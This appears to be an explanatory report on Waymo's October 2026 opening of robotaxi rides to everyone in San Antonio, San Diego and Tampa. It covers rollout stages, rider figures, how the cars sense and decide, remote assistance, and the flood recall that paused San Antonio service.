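# Waymo's opening of driverless rides to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, October 2026

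## What changed in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026?

Waymo is a Californian company that runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. On 14 October 2026 it opened its service in San Antonio (Texas), San Diego (California) and Tampa (Florida) to anyone who downloads its app. Until then, people in the three cities had to join an interest list in the app and wait for an invitation. Waymo's blog post *From the road* (2026) announced the change and also covered rides to and from San Antonio International Airport.

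Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo, which began in 2009 as a secret Google project, according to CultureMap San Antonio, a local news site. Waymo runs a ride-hailing service, like Uber and Lyft, in which customers order a car through a phone app. The rider requests a car, chooses a pickup point, looks for their initials on a light on the roof, and unlocks the door from the phone, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). In Atlanta and Austin, people can order Waymo's cars only through Uber, as WUSF's *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026) notes. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa use Waymo's own app, so Waymo alone decided when to end the queue for access there.

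Before 14 October, a visitor in San Antonio for a three-day conference could hardly expect to join a waitlist of unknown length and get a car before flying home. After the opening, the same visitor could install the app at the airport and order a car to a downtown hotel. Little changed for residents who already had an invitation. Waymo announced no new neighbourhoods, freeway driving or fleet expansion that day. Local reporters focused on the end of the waitlist, as in CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026), published the next day.

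In October, Waymo's rides to San Antonio's airport opened to everyone. Airport rides had begun on 31 March, according to KSAT's *Waymo expands service in Alamo City with San Antonio International Airport transportation* (2026), although Waymo's post presented the cars as the newest way to catch a flight in the city. The cars dropped passengers at the terminal kerb and collected them in the ride-hailing area. Only people with an invitation could use the service then, and it ran for three weeks before Waymo suspended all its San Antonio rides.

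### The stages by which Waymo opens a city

Waymo follows much the same sequence in each new place. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company called its method an "operational playbook" and described removing the human driver, once a technical feat, as routine.

In KSAT's *Waymo’s driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026), Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli explained that the company first makes a detailed three-dimensional map of the city, recording turn-only lanes, complicated junctions and changes of speed limit. Employees drive the cars through the streets, and then the automated system drives while an employee, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.

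Next the specialist gets out and the car drives with nobody at the wheel, which Waymo calls "fully autonomous" or "rider-only" driving. At first only Waymo employees may ride. After some weeks or months, Waymo starts inviting members of the public from the interest list in batches. Finally it drops the list and lets anyone ride. According to Dallas Innovates' *The waitlist is over*, which cites the technology site TechCrunch, Waymo has used such a list in every new market.

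Waymo wrote in *Ready to Ride* (2026) that it was inviting people gradually to keep the service "seamless" while it scaled up its operations. Officials in Orlando, another Florida city where Waymo admitted riders in stages, spoke of ensuring safety and building public confidence, according to WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). Both explanations may be true, but Waymo's fits the last stage better, because opening the service to everyone does not change how the cars drive. It lets more people call them, so they probably make more trips. Driverless rides had begun six weeks before 14 October in San Diego and Tampa, and almost eight months before in San Antonio.

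San Antonio had the longest run-up. CultureMap San Antonio's *Self-driving car service Waymo launches rides to San Antonio airport* reports that Waymo first tested on the city's roads in May 2025, during a multi-city "road trip" to map streets and calm local worries, and started giving rides to employees around November. On 18 November, Waymo took the human drivers out of its cars in Miami and promised to do the same in San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Orlando "over the coming weeks", according to *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025).

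The first members of the public rode in San Antonio on 24 February 2026, the same day as in Dallas, Houston and Orlando. Bonelli would not tell Axios how many people were in the first group. The company committed to opening the service to everyone "later this year", and did so despite a long interruption. By 21 April it had suspended its San Antonio operations because floodwater had swept away an empty car, according to FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026). Passengers could ride again by 17 September, when Karlis (2026) reported it in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away*. New riders still had to join the waiting list, and the local fleet had only a few dozen cars, as reported in CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

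Waymo moved faster in San Diego and Tampa. In Tampa, it began mapping and testing with human drivers in late 2025, and by February it had held training sessions with city and county rescue services, WUSF reported. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon remove the human specialists supervising its cars in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas, with only employees as passengers at first. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) and a Quartz report (2026), both published that day, focused on the specialists' removal, and Quartz noted that Waymo had set no date for opening rides to the public.

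*Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reports that Waymo's San Diego service received its last official approval in August. On 20 August, a reporter for the Times of San Diego rode around the Balboa Park area in a car with an empty driver's seat. Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on 1 September, according to its announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

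FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa* reported at the time that the company would keep adding riders "over the next few months". Waymo opened the service to everyone six weeks after the first public rides, compared with 23 weeks in Dallas, 25 in Houston and seven in Orlando. It gave no reason for the shorter wait in San Diego and Tampa, so it is unclear whether the cars did especially well there, the company had enough of them ready, or it wanted to open more cities before the end of the year.

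### Where and when the cars run

Anyone may ride, but Waymo picks people up and drops them off only within a mapped zone called a service area.

San Antonio's zone covered more than 60 square miles when the service began in February. It ran from North Star Mall south to the rodeo fairgrounds and the Frost Bank Center, and included downtown, the River Walk, the Alamo and the convention centre, according to KSAT. Axios also lists the Pearl, Southtown, Alamo Heights and Government Hill. Tampa's first zone covered nearly 50 square miles. It included Hyde Park, Westshore, Water Street, Ybor City, the football stadium, the ice hockey arena and the aquarium, according to FOX 13. Waymo was also testing across the bay in Pinellas County and aimed to serve St Petersburg later.

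Estimates of the size of San Diego's zone differ. Before the launch, when the map was not yet public, the Times of San Diego put it at about 40 square miles, from Pacific Beach and most of Point Loma on the coast through Mission Valley, Uptown and downtown to Barrio Logan in the south. KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) put it at about 50 square miles when the rides began on 1 September. The later figure is probably better. All these sizes date from the first public rides, and the October announcement did not update them.

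In February, Waymo kept its San Antonio cars off highways, and in San Diego it planned neither freeway nor airport trips "in the early going". Its October post didn't mention freeways in any of the three cities, and the only airport it named was San Antonio's. Staying off highways can make trips much longer. Before Waymo allowed its cars onto highways in Miami, one trip from near the airport to the Brickell district took almost an hour, compared with the usual 25 minutes, according to the Miami Herald's *Self-driving Waymo cars hit the highway in Miami*. Unlike San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Miami got highway trips on the day it opened to everyone, in April, although riders still had to ask for them in the app.

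In July, Waymo described its network as available "24/7" in the cities where anyone can ride. Its October post listed no separate hours for the three new cities, so service there is presumably also around the clock.

### How many people had already ridden?

Waymo's October announcement contains only one figure, the company's own rough count of "hundreds of thousands of riders" in the three cities since opening there earlier in the year. Waymo did not break the number down by city or define a rider.

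"Hundreds of thousands" of riders means at least 200,000. San Antonio had about 12 weeks of passenger service before the opening, eight between 24 February and the April suspension and four after the September restart. San Diego and Tampa had about six weeks each. Over the combined 24 weeks of service, 200,000 riders would average about 8,300 per city per week.

Waymo has published comparable numbers for cities it opened earlier. Its *From the road* (2026) post of 4 August reported nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas by that date. Waymo also reported more than 100,000 in Houston by 20 August. WKMG reported more than 60,000 in Orlando by 15 April.

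| City | First public rides (2026) | Open to all | Weeks of service | Riders reported | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | 24 February | 15 April | 7 | more than 60,000 | 8,400 |
| Dallas | 24 February | 4 August | 23 | nearly 150,000 | 6,500 |
| Houston | 24 February | 20 August | 25 | more than 100,000 | 4,000 |
| San Antonio | 24 February | 14 October | 12 | no separate figure | |
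| San Diego | 1 September | 14 October | 6 | no separate figure | |
| Tampa | 1 September | 14 October | 6 | no separate figure | |
| Last three together | | | 24 | at least 200,000 | 8,300 |

So the three cities would have had to gain riders faster than Dallas, twice as fast as Houston, and about as fast as Orlando. The Dallas and Houston averages use calendar weeks, and any pause in service would push them up. They also cover a much longer period than Orlando's seven weeks. A new service can work through its backlog of keen early applicants in the first weeks, so Orlando is probably the fairer comparison for San Diego and Tampa.

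The size of the zone seems to matter too. Houston began with about 25 square miles, according to KERA News (2026), Dallas had 50 and Orlando 60, and the average number of new riders per week rises in the same order. Each city gained roughly 130 to 160 new riders per square mile per week. Applying that range to the zones and weeks of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa gives a total of about 170,000 to 210,000. Three cities are weak evidence for a general rule, but this estimate makes the claim at least plausible.

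The size of the San Antonio fleet suggests the opposite. Waymo announced in March that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, a figure the Times of San Diego repeats, and CultureMap San Antonio reports that it had 3,791 cars in May. The average was therefore about 130 rides per car per week. If the "few dozen" cars in San Antonio were as many as 50, they would have completed about 79,000 trips in 12 weeks at that pace, and some of those trips must have gone to repeat riders. San Diego and Tampa would then have had to supply at least 120,000 riders between them in six weeks, or 10,000 a week each, a faster rate than Orlando's. On 1 September Waymo had put the number of people signed up at "tens of thousands" in each city. The lists could have grown quickly after that, but Waymo would have had to invite nearly everyone on them, and nearly everyone would have had to take a ride.

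Much of the difficulty goes away if "riders" includes more than the individual people who ordered a car. News outlets have interpreted the word differently. The Miami Herald wrote that Miami's 100,000 "gained access" to the service, which could include people who received an invitation and never used it. WKMG wrote that the combined 150,000 in Miami and Orlando had taken trips, and FOX 4 likewise reported in *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends* that nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas.

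For Dallas and Houston, and for Miami and Orlando in *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026), Waymo counted riders "from our interest list" or "from our initial interest list". It left those words out in October. The total would easily pass 200,000 if it included friends and family who came along, or counted a regular customer once per trip. A total that high is harder to believe if it counts only individual account holders who had each taken at least one ride, though the published numbers do not rule it out.

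## How does the car drive with nobody at the wheel?

The Waymo Driver, a system of sensors, computers and software, drives the cars in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Many times a second, it detects what is around the car, works out the car's position, predicts how everyone nearby will move, and sets a path and speed. Staff in distant offices can give the software information when its confidence is low, but they do not steer.

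### One trip, from request to drop-off

If a visitor near the Alamo orders a ride to the Pearl, a district of shops and restaurants just north of downtown San Antonio, Waymo's software assigns an available car and plans a route over mapped streets, much as a satnav would. Under the limits Waymo set in February, the route could not use a highway. To pick up the visitor, the car has to find a safe and legal place to stop, which may be a short walk away.

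After the visitor starts the trip, the car must pull out into traffic. The sensors pick up cyclists and approaching cars, and the software estimates whether the gap is big enough. A left turn across oncoming traffic needs the same kind of estimate, because the oncoming driver may speed up, brake or turn. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the car can wait or go round it, and may send remote staff a question in the meantime.

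As the car pulls up to the kerb at the Pearl, it relies on short-range laser sensors that measure distance to the centimetre, which Waymo (2026) considers critical near pedestrians and cyclists and when car doors open. After the visitor leaves, remote staff may check that the cabin is empty and clean enough for the next rider.

### What each sensor measures

Cameras capture colour and fine detail, and they are the only sensors on the car that can tell a red light from a green one or read a road sign. But an ordinary camera image doesn't directly measure distance, and darkness, glare, raindrops, dirt and ice all reduce its quality. Waymo's newest cameras have 17-megapixel sensors that can pick out detail in deep shadow even with headlights shining straight at them, and built-in cleaning systems keep the cameras clear.

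Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths has travelled to an object about 30 metres away and back. Many pulses build up a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as by day. Rain, snow and spray from other vehicles scatter the beams, and very reflective signs can distort the picture. Waymo redesigned its lidar to reduce both problems, but gave no measurements of the improvement.

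Radar does the same job with radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and darkness much more easily. It also measures speed directly, because a moving object changes the frequency of the waves it reflects. Waymo's technical post mentions no weakness in its radar, but radar generally gives a coarser picture than lidar, and reflections from metal surfaces can look like objects that are not there.

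The cars also have microphones that pick up the sound of sirens and railway crossings. The system can often tell which direction a siren is coming from before the emergency vehicle is in view.

The argument for carrying several kinds of sensor is that they tend to fail in different conditions. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting the lidar or radar. But some hazards are hard for all of them. None directly measures the depth of water on a road, and San Antonio's service stopped in April because of a flooded street.

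### From measurements to a decision

The software has to work out which lane the car is in, and satellite positioning is too imprecise for that. It can be off by several metres, especially among tall buildings, and a lane is only about three and a half metres wide. So the software compares what the sensors detect with a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand, lining up fixed features such as kerbs, poles and walls. Between matches, it estimates the car's position using sensors that track the car's movement.

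The map also shows things the system cannot yet detect, such as a turn-only lane around the next bend. But the map can become outdated. If roadworks move a lane overnight, the system has to follow its live measurements instead, which is why temporary layouts such as freeway construction zones are difficult.

The software next predicts several ways each road user might move and how likely each one is. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb might stay there or step out, and a cyclist coming up behind a parked car will probably swing around it. The software then compares paths the car could take over the next few seconds, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, progress and comfort. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second before the software repeats the comparison with new measurements.

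Much of the car's driving now depends on models that learn from recorded driving, while older systems relied more on rules engineers wrote by hand. In December 2025 Waymo described the large model behind its system, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, trained with Google's Gemini AI model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a component that predicts how other people will move and proposes paths for the car. Waymo trains smaller, faster models to imitate the large one, and separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

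Waymo also tests the software in simulation. Engineers can take a real encounter and change it, for instance by making another driver brake later. In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered. Waymo's published examples included a flooded street. Two months later a real flood swept away the car in San Antonio, so being able to simulate a hazard evidently didn't guarantee that the cars on the road could handle it.

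### Which cars serve which city?

Two generations of the Waymo Driver are in use. The fifth runs on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. The sixth debuted on the Ojai, a roomier, minivan-like electric vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. When Waymo (2026) began offering public rides in the Ojai in May, it pointed out the interior braille, screen reader support and a handle built into the seat to help people get in and out.

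The newer system has fewer sensors. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views reaching up to 500 metres. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, the Jaguar has 29 cameras and five lidars, and the total number of sensors fell by 42%. Waymo says that fewer, sharper cameras can cover the same surroundings at lower cost. That is plausible, but all the comparisons come from Waymo, and the older system has a much longer driving record. Waymo had already driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel when it announced in February 2026 that the sixth generation would start driving without anyone at the wheel too.

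Waymo's spokesman told Axios in February that the first San Antonio fleet consisted of "dozens" of Jaguars and would grow to hundreds. The fleet was still small when passenger service restarted in September, and Waymo did not mention the Ojai in its announcements for the city, so the cars there are probably still Jaguars.

The evidence clearly suggests that Waymo uses the Ojai in San Diego. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates the state's passenger services, approved Waymo's safety plan for the vehicle and a larger operating territory on 14 August. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* had already named San Diego as one of the next cities for the Ojai, when Waymo had about 300 in commercial service. At the September launch, Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that riders in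 San Diego and Denver were getting the Zeekr-built Ojai.

Tampa is harder to settle. Waymo (2025) prepared the city with Jaguars, which it started bringing in that November. But at the September launch its marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, said that the new services in San Diego, Tampa and Colorado brought Waymo's "newest vehicle platform and next-generation driver" to more riders. Read literally, this puts the Ojai in Tampa too. (The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is newer still, but in July Waymo was only testing it with an employee behind the wheel.)

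Neither AutoTechInsight nor Electrek listed Tampa among the Ojai's cities. Electrek's article is not fully reliable, because it also said anyone could hail a ride immediately, when Waymo was still inviting people in stages. AutoTechInsight's list came earlier and could have changed. Philion may have been speaking loosely about all three launches, or Tampa may have both vehicles. Waymo (2026) named no models when it opened the three cities to everyone in October, so Tampa's fleet remains uncertain.

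### Remote assistance

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people who can advise the vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this work at Aurora, a maker of self-driving trucks, to that of a dispatcher who tells a human driver about an unusual road closure but leaves the driving to the driver.

Interiano was answering Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, answered the same inquiry on 17 February 2026. According to McNamara, a Waymo car sends a request when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to an available agent trained in that type of question. The agent might confirm whether the cabin is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then moves on to another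 car's request.

Agents answer in seconds, and the car stays in control while it waits. In the "vast majority" of cases, McNamara wrote, the software resolves the question before the agent replies. The software can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In a video Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, then moved on once the road was clear.

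Agents cannot take over the steering, brakes or accelerator, and they do not watch the cars continuously for trouble. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. After a collision, a separate team based in the United States speaks to the passengers and police and arranges towing.

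In February about 70 agents were on duty at any one time, roughly half of them in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo's public defence of the practice, McNamara compared that figure with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent. The fleet was then making 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour on average, so the agents had an average of less than two minutes of working time for each trip.

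The cars drove an average of ten miles for every trip, so staff could not have been secretly driving them. Staff could still have answered a question or two on every ride. These figures predate the first passengers in San Diego and Tampa, and Waymo did not break them down by city.

#### Can a car that gets help be "fully autonomous"?

The car drives itself under the definition Waymo uses. The engineering standards that McNamara cites distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by who steers, brakes, accelerates and reacts to traffic in real time. In a Waymo car the software does all of that, even when a human has suggested where to go. If the connection drops, the car can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over.

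*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, argues that cars which often need human help "still rely heavily on human intervention", whatever the technical definition. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. McNamara called the data a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little because the cars resolve most of them without help. But Markey had also asked what share of the sessions changed the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would largely meet McNamara's objection.

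A more serious criticism is that remote agents can give the car bad advice. Waymo says the software refuses suggestions it judges unsafe. But according to Markey's office, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a factual question it asked because its sensors did not settle the matter.

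Markey's staff also object to the offices in the Philippines. No other company in the inquiry used overseas agents, and Waymo's agents there hold local driving licences, not American ones. Waymo replies that it checks their driving records, trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and retrains them every six months. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to reach the car from abroad and 150 from an American office.

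The extra tenth of a second matters much less for advice that takes several seconds to give than it would if the agents were driving. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The better objection seems to be that agents may be unfamiliar with American roads, although the staff's report did not establish where the agent in the school bus case worked or which licence that person held.

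Waymo can cite one outside audit of its remote staff. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a company that certifies products and processes, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote offices and concluded that the work met the industry's guidelines and counted as assistance, not driving. Such an audit tests procedures and training, not how often agents are wrong. Markey planned a bill to set rules for the location, qualifications and response times of remote staff and to make companies report on their work.

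### What a new city requires

Waymo approves its system for particular roads, speeds and weather. Engineers and regulators call these limits the system's "operational design domain". A car that drives well on a dry street in San Diego may not be ready for a freeway there, or for a thunderstorm in Tampa.

In each city, the system needs a new map and must follow local rules. Texas, California and Florida have separate traffic codes, and local authorities add limits on stopping, turning and driving near schools. Some rules, such as a ban on a left turn, can go into the map. Others depend on what is happening at the time, so the software has to recognise, for example, when a school bus is letting children off and the car must stop.

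Waymo spent months checking the system on local streets in San Diego and Tampa before the first public rides. It did not publish how many miles it tested in either city or how often an employee had to take over. Public rides began in San Antonio about nine months after the first test drives there, and in Tampa about nine months after the Jaguars arrived.

Heavy rain is probably the biggest constraint on the cars in San Antonio and Tampa. Before passengers returned in San Antonio, Waymo made its weather alerts react faster and updated the software that detects floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio.

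Waymo still stops the service when the weather is bad enough. On 18 November it suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported. Five days later it paused them again before forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Both times Waymo made the decision for the whole region rather than leaving it to each car. Riders in San Antonio and Tampa can probably expect similar interruptions.

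Regulators can also narrow the operating conditions. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) that California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents. Such a ban would have little effect in San Diego if the cars there were still driving only on ordinary streets, as Waymo had planned for the early months.

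Before the system drives on public roads without a human driver, it goes through what Waymo calls a formal safety review. Waymo has published the criteria for passing, which cover the predicted risk of collisions, performance in collision-avoidance tests, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often a car gets stuck or holds up traffic. So a car that never hit anything could still fail, for example by blocking junctions.

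Outsiders can see Waymo's criteria, but the company applies them itself. It included no results from the review in its September and October launch announcements for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

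## Why did San Antonio lose passenger service for five months?

Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, after one of its empty cars slowed for a flooded road but drove into the water and ended up in a creek. Passenger service resumed around 17 September, about 150 days later. The interruption lasted almost three times as long as the service had run before it.

### The flood of 20 April

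San Antonio International Airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that Monday, according to WMMO (2026). During the night, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which published the report as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then carried it into Salado Creek.

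The car detected the water, but its software responded wrongly, so better detection alone might not have saved the car. Waymo left the report's section on the cause of the defect blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the defect to the lack of a rule forcing the software to make a full stop for water. That explanation fits Waymo's description, but the description would also fit if the software had such a rule and needed more certainty before applying it.

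Waymo did not recover the car until Friday. The city's park police let the company's crew in along a trail beside the creek, according to a San Antonio Express-News report that Government Technology republished as *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

It was the second Waymo car to get caught in San Antonio floodwater that month. About two weeks earlier, high water had stranded another empty car near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, north of downtown. Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts on 20 April and omits the earlier case. It is unclear whether the earlier car also detected the water and kept going, so the two events may not share a cause. But Waymo already had reason to worry about floods, because its cars had got stuck in Phoenix with passengers on board, including in a storm the previous September that halted service there for three days.

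### When did the service stop?

Waymo probably paused its San Antonio operations on Monday 20 April, though local reports disagree about the date. WMMO reported that the pause began that day, and FOX 4 described operations as already suspended the next day. A week later the Express-News also dated the citywide shutdown to 20 April. But Sundeen, a business reporter at the San Antonio Report, wrote that Waymo started pulling vehicles off the road on 24 April. The reports from the time are more convincing, especially as Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, which could easily have been confused with the shutdown.

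Waymo kept its cars on the road in San Antonio after it stopped carrying passengers. By late April it was running what it called "validation testing", with trained specialists in the cars, and in May its vehicles were still driving around the city without riders.

### How a software recall works

A recall is a legal procedure. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA, describe the problem and explain how it will fix it. Owners of an ordinary car then get a letter asking them to take it to a garage. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and can change their software and operating limits itself, so it had no owners or dealers to notify.

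Recall 26E026 covers 3,791 vehicles, all of those equipped to drive without a human. It applies to the fifth and sixth generations of the automated driving system, as it operated before 20 April. On "higher speed roadways", the system "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had this defect, so any of them might have made the same mistake.

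On the day of the flood, Waymo imposed an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. For example, a warning of intense rain could close a 40 mph road beside a creek to the cars while leaving streets on higher ground open. This made the cars less likely to meet deep water on a fast road, but no better at dealing with it.

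The Safety Board made the recall decision four days later. Sources give three different dates for the filing. Waymo gave 30 April, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, while NHTSA's reply to the company gives 1 May and the published report is dated 6 May. Manufacturers must report a defect within five working days of identifying it, which here meant by 1 May, so the 6 May version is probably a resubmission.

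In its reply dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the recall but marked the remedy as "not supplied" because Waymo had written that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA required Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report. It also reminded Waymo that it must file eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones.

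It is unclear whether Waymo has filed the amended report. For a later recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists Waymo's fix as software updates that help the cars recognise such zones and slow down in them. The software update that Waymo announced in September may be the equivalent fix for the flood recall, but that is a guess.

CultureMap San Antonio (2026) reported that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 vehicles after a flood in Atlanta in May and gradually brought them back over the summer, starting with drier places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's filing contradicts this. Waymo submitted it before the Atlanta flood, and the remedy restricted the cars but kept them in service. The mistake may come from a separate decision in May, when Waymo suspended freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Miami because of the construction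 zone problem. It began resuming those trips on 25 June.

### Why is deep water hard to judge?

A film of water and a flooded dip in the road can look much the same to a car's sensors, which mostly detect the water's surface. Storm water is usually too muddy for cameras to see the road underneath. A lidar beam from two metres above the ground hits water 40 metres ahead at an angle of only about three degrees, and at that angle still water acts like a mirror, reflecting most of the laser light away from the car. The water may then appear as a hole in the lidar image or as a false image of something else. Radar waves also reflect off the surface without reaching the road below.

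According to CSBN News (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech similarly told a local broadcaster, Atlanta News First, that lidar pulses reflect unpredictably from water and that heavy rain makes it harder to estimate distances from camera images. CSBN News is a weak second-hand source, but the physics is not controversial.

If the software can find the edge of the water against a kerb, it could use a detailed map to work out the depth, by subtracting the height of the road from the height of the water. But that assumes the road is still as Waymo mapped it, and floodwater can wash away the surface or hide a stalled car.

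The danger depends on the current as well as the depth, because water both lifts and pushes a car. A two-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres would float once the water rose about 25 centimetres above its floor, assuming none leaked in. Its tyres would lose their grip before that, and a fairly weak current could then push it off the road.

Cars meet harmless puddles far more often than dangerous floods, so software that stopped for any standing water would usually stop unnecessarily. If one wet patch in 1,000 were impassable, software that judged 99% of patches correctly would still stop for about ten harmless patches for every real flood.

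Each of those stops is somewhat risky on a fast road. A car doing 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop gently, compared with 21 metres at 25 mph, so the software has to decide whether to stop while the water is still far away and hard to assess. Drivers behind, on a wet road in poor visibility, may not expect the car to stop.

SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggested that Waymo had overcorrected for earlier software that stopped in traffic for small puddles. This is speculation based on a Reddit video, but the software does have to balance the risk of stopping unnecessarily against the risk of driving into a flood. Driving on was still a poor choice once the system detected that the water might be impassable, because an unnecessary stop delays traffic and might cause a rear-end collision, while driving into a flood can drown the passengers.

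### What Atlanta showed about the interim limits

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo had to recover an empty car that got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown, and said the water had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. One video showed a stalled Waymo on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. A local reporter documented a ride in which the car repeatedly tried to get through flooded streets.

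The Next Web concluded that Waymo's software patch had failed. The interim limits did not keep the cars out of floodwater, but they could work only if Waymo knew about the danger in advance. In Atlanta, the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo says it monitors live conditions as well as official alerts, but it did not react in time that afternoon.

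The limits may also have been too narrow, since Waymo designed them for "higher-speed" roads. If the Midtown street had a low speed limit, the limits might not have applied there even with a perfect forecast.

By 21 May, with San Antonio already closed, Waymo had also paused rides in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. On 27 May the Miami Herald reported that Nashville was paused too, and attributed the pauses partly to forecasts of more heavy rain. Atlanta's service resumed that day after a week's pause. Waymo then told CBS News Atlanta that rides had resumed in every city where it had paused them. That statement must have excluded San Antonio, where rides did not resume for another 16 weeks.

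San Antonio was close to getting its service back before the Atlanta flood. On 10 May, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) reported that rides would probably resume that week. According to SFist, Waymo told CNBC that it was "readying operations to resume public rides" in the city. The Atlanta flood probably delayed the return further, because it exposed the weakness of the limits that an early return would have relied on.

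Houston and Dallas reopened much sooner than San Antonio. San Antonio may have needed more work because its creeks can rise very quickly and many roads cross them at low points. It was also a new market with a small fleet and was not yet open to everyone, so a long closure cost Waymo less there than it would have in an established market. Waymo gave neither explanation, and both may have played a part.

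### Did NHTSA investigate the floods?

There is no firm evidence that NHTSA opened a formal investigation into the floods. SFist, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Waymo announced the recall after federal regulators had opened one. But Waymo's chronology lists no investigation between the flood and the decision by the company's Safety Board, and NHTSA's letter of 11 May does not mention one. Transport Topics, a trade publication, traces the recall to the San Antonio incident.

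In late April, NHTSA had not said whether it would investigate. A month later, The Next Web reported that Waymo was under two active investigations, both into other kinds of failure. One followed a January collision in which a car struck a child.

NHTSA's structure may explain part of the confusion. Its Office of Defects Investigation includes a recall division, whose head signed the letter, so a company can deal with that office over a recall without being under investigation. NHTSA may still have asked Waymo questions informally.

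### What changed before passengers returned?

Waymo's cars drove themselves around the city without customers for a few weeks before passengers returned, according to CultureMap San Antonio.

Waymo sped up its weather alerts, improved flood detection and updated the software to reroute the car in response to floodwater. CultureMap San Antonio also mentions an audit of potential flood zones, but does so in a mistaken account of the fleet's withdrawal.

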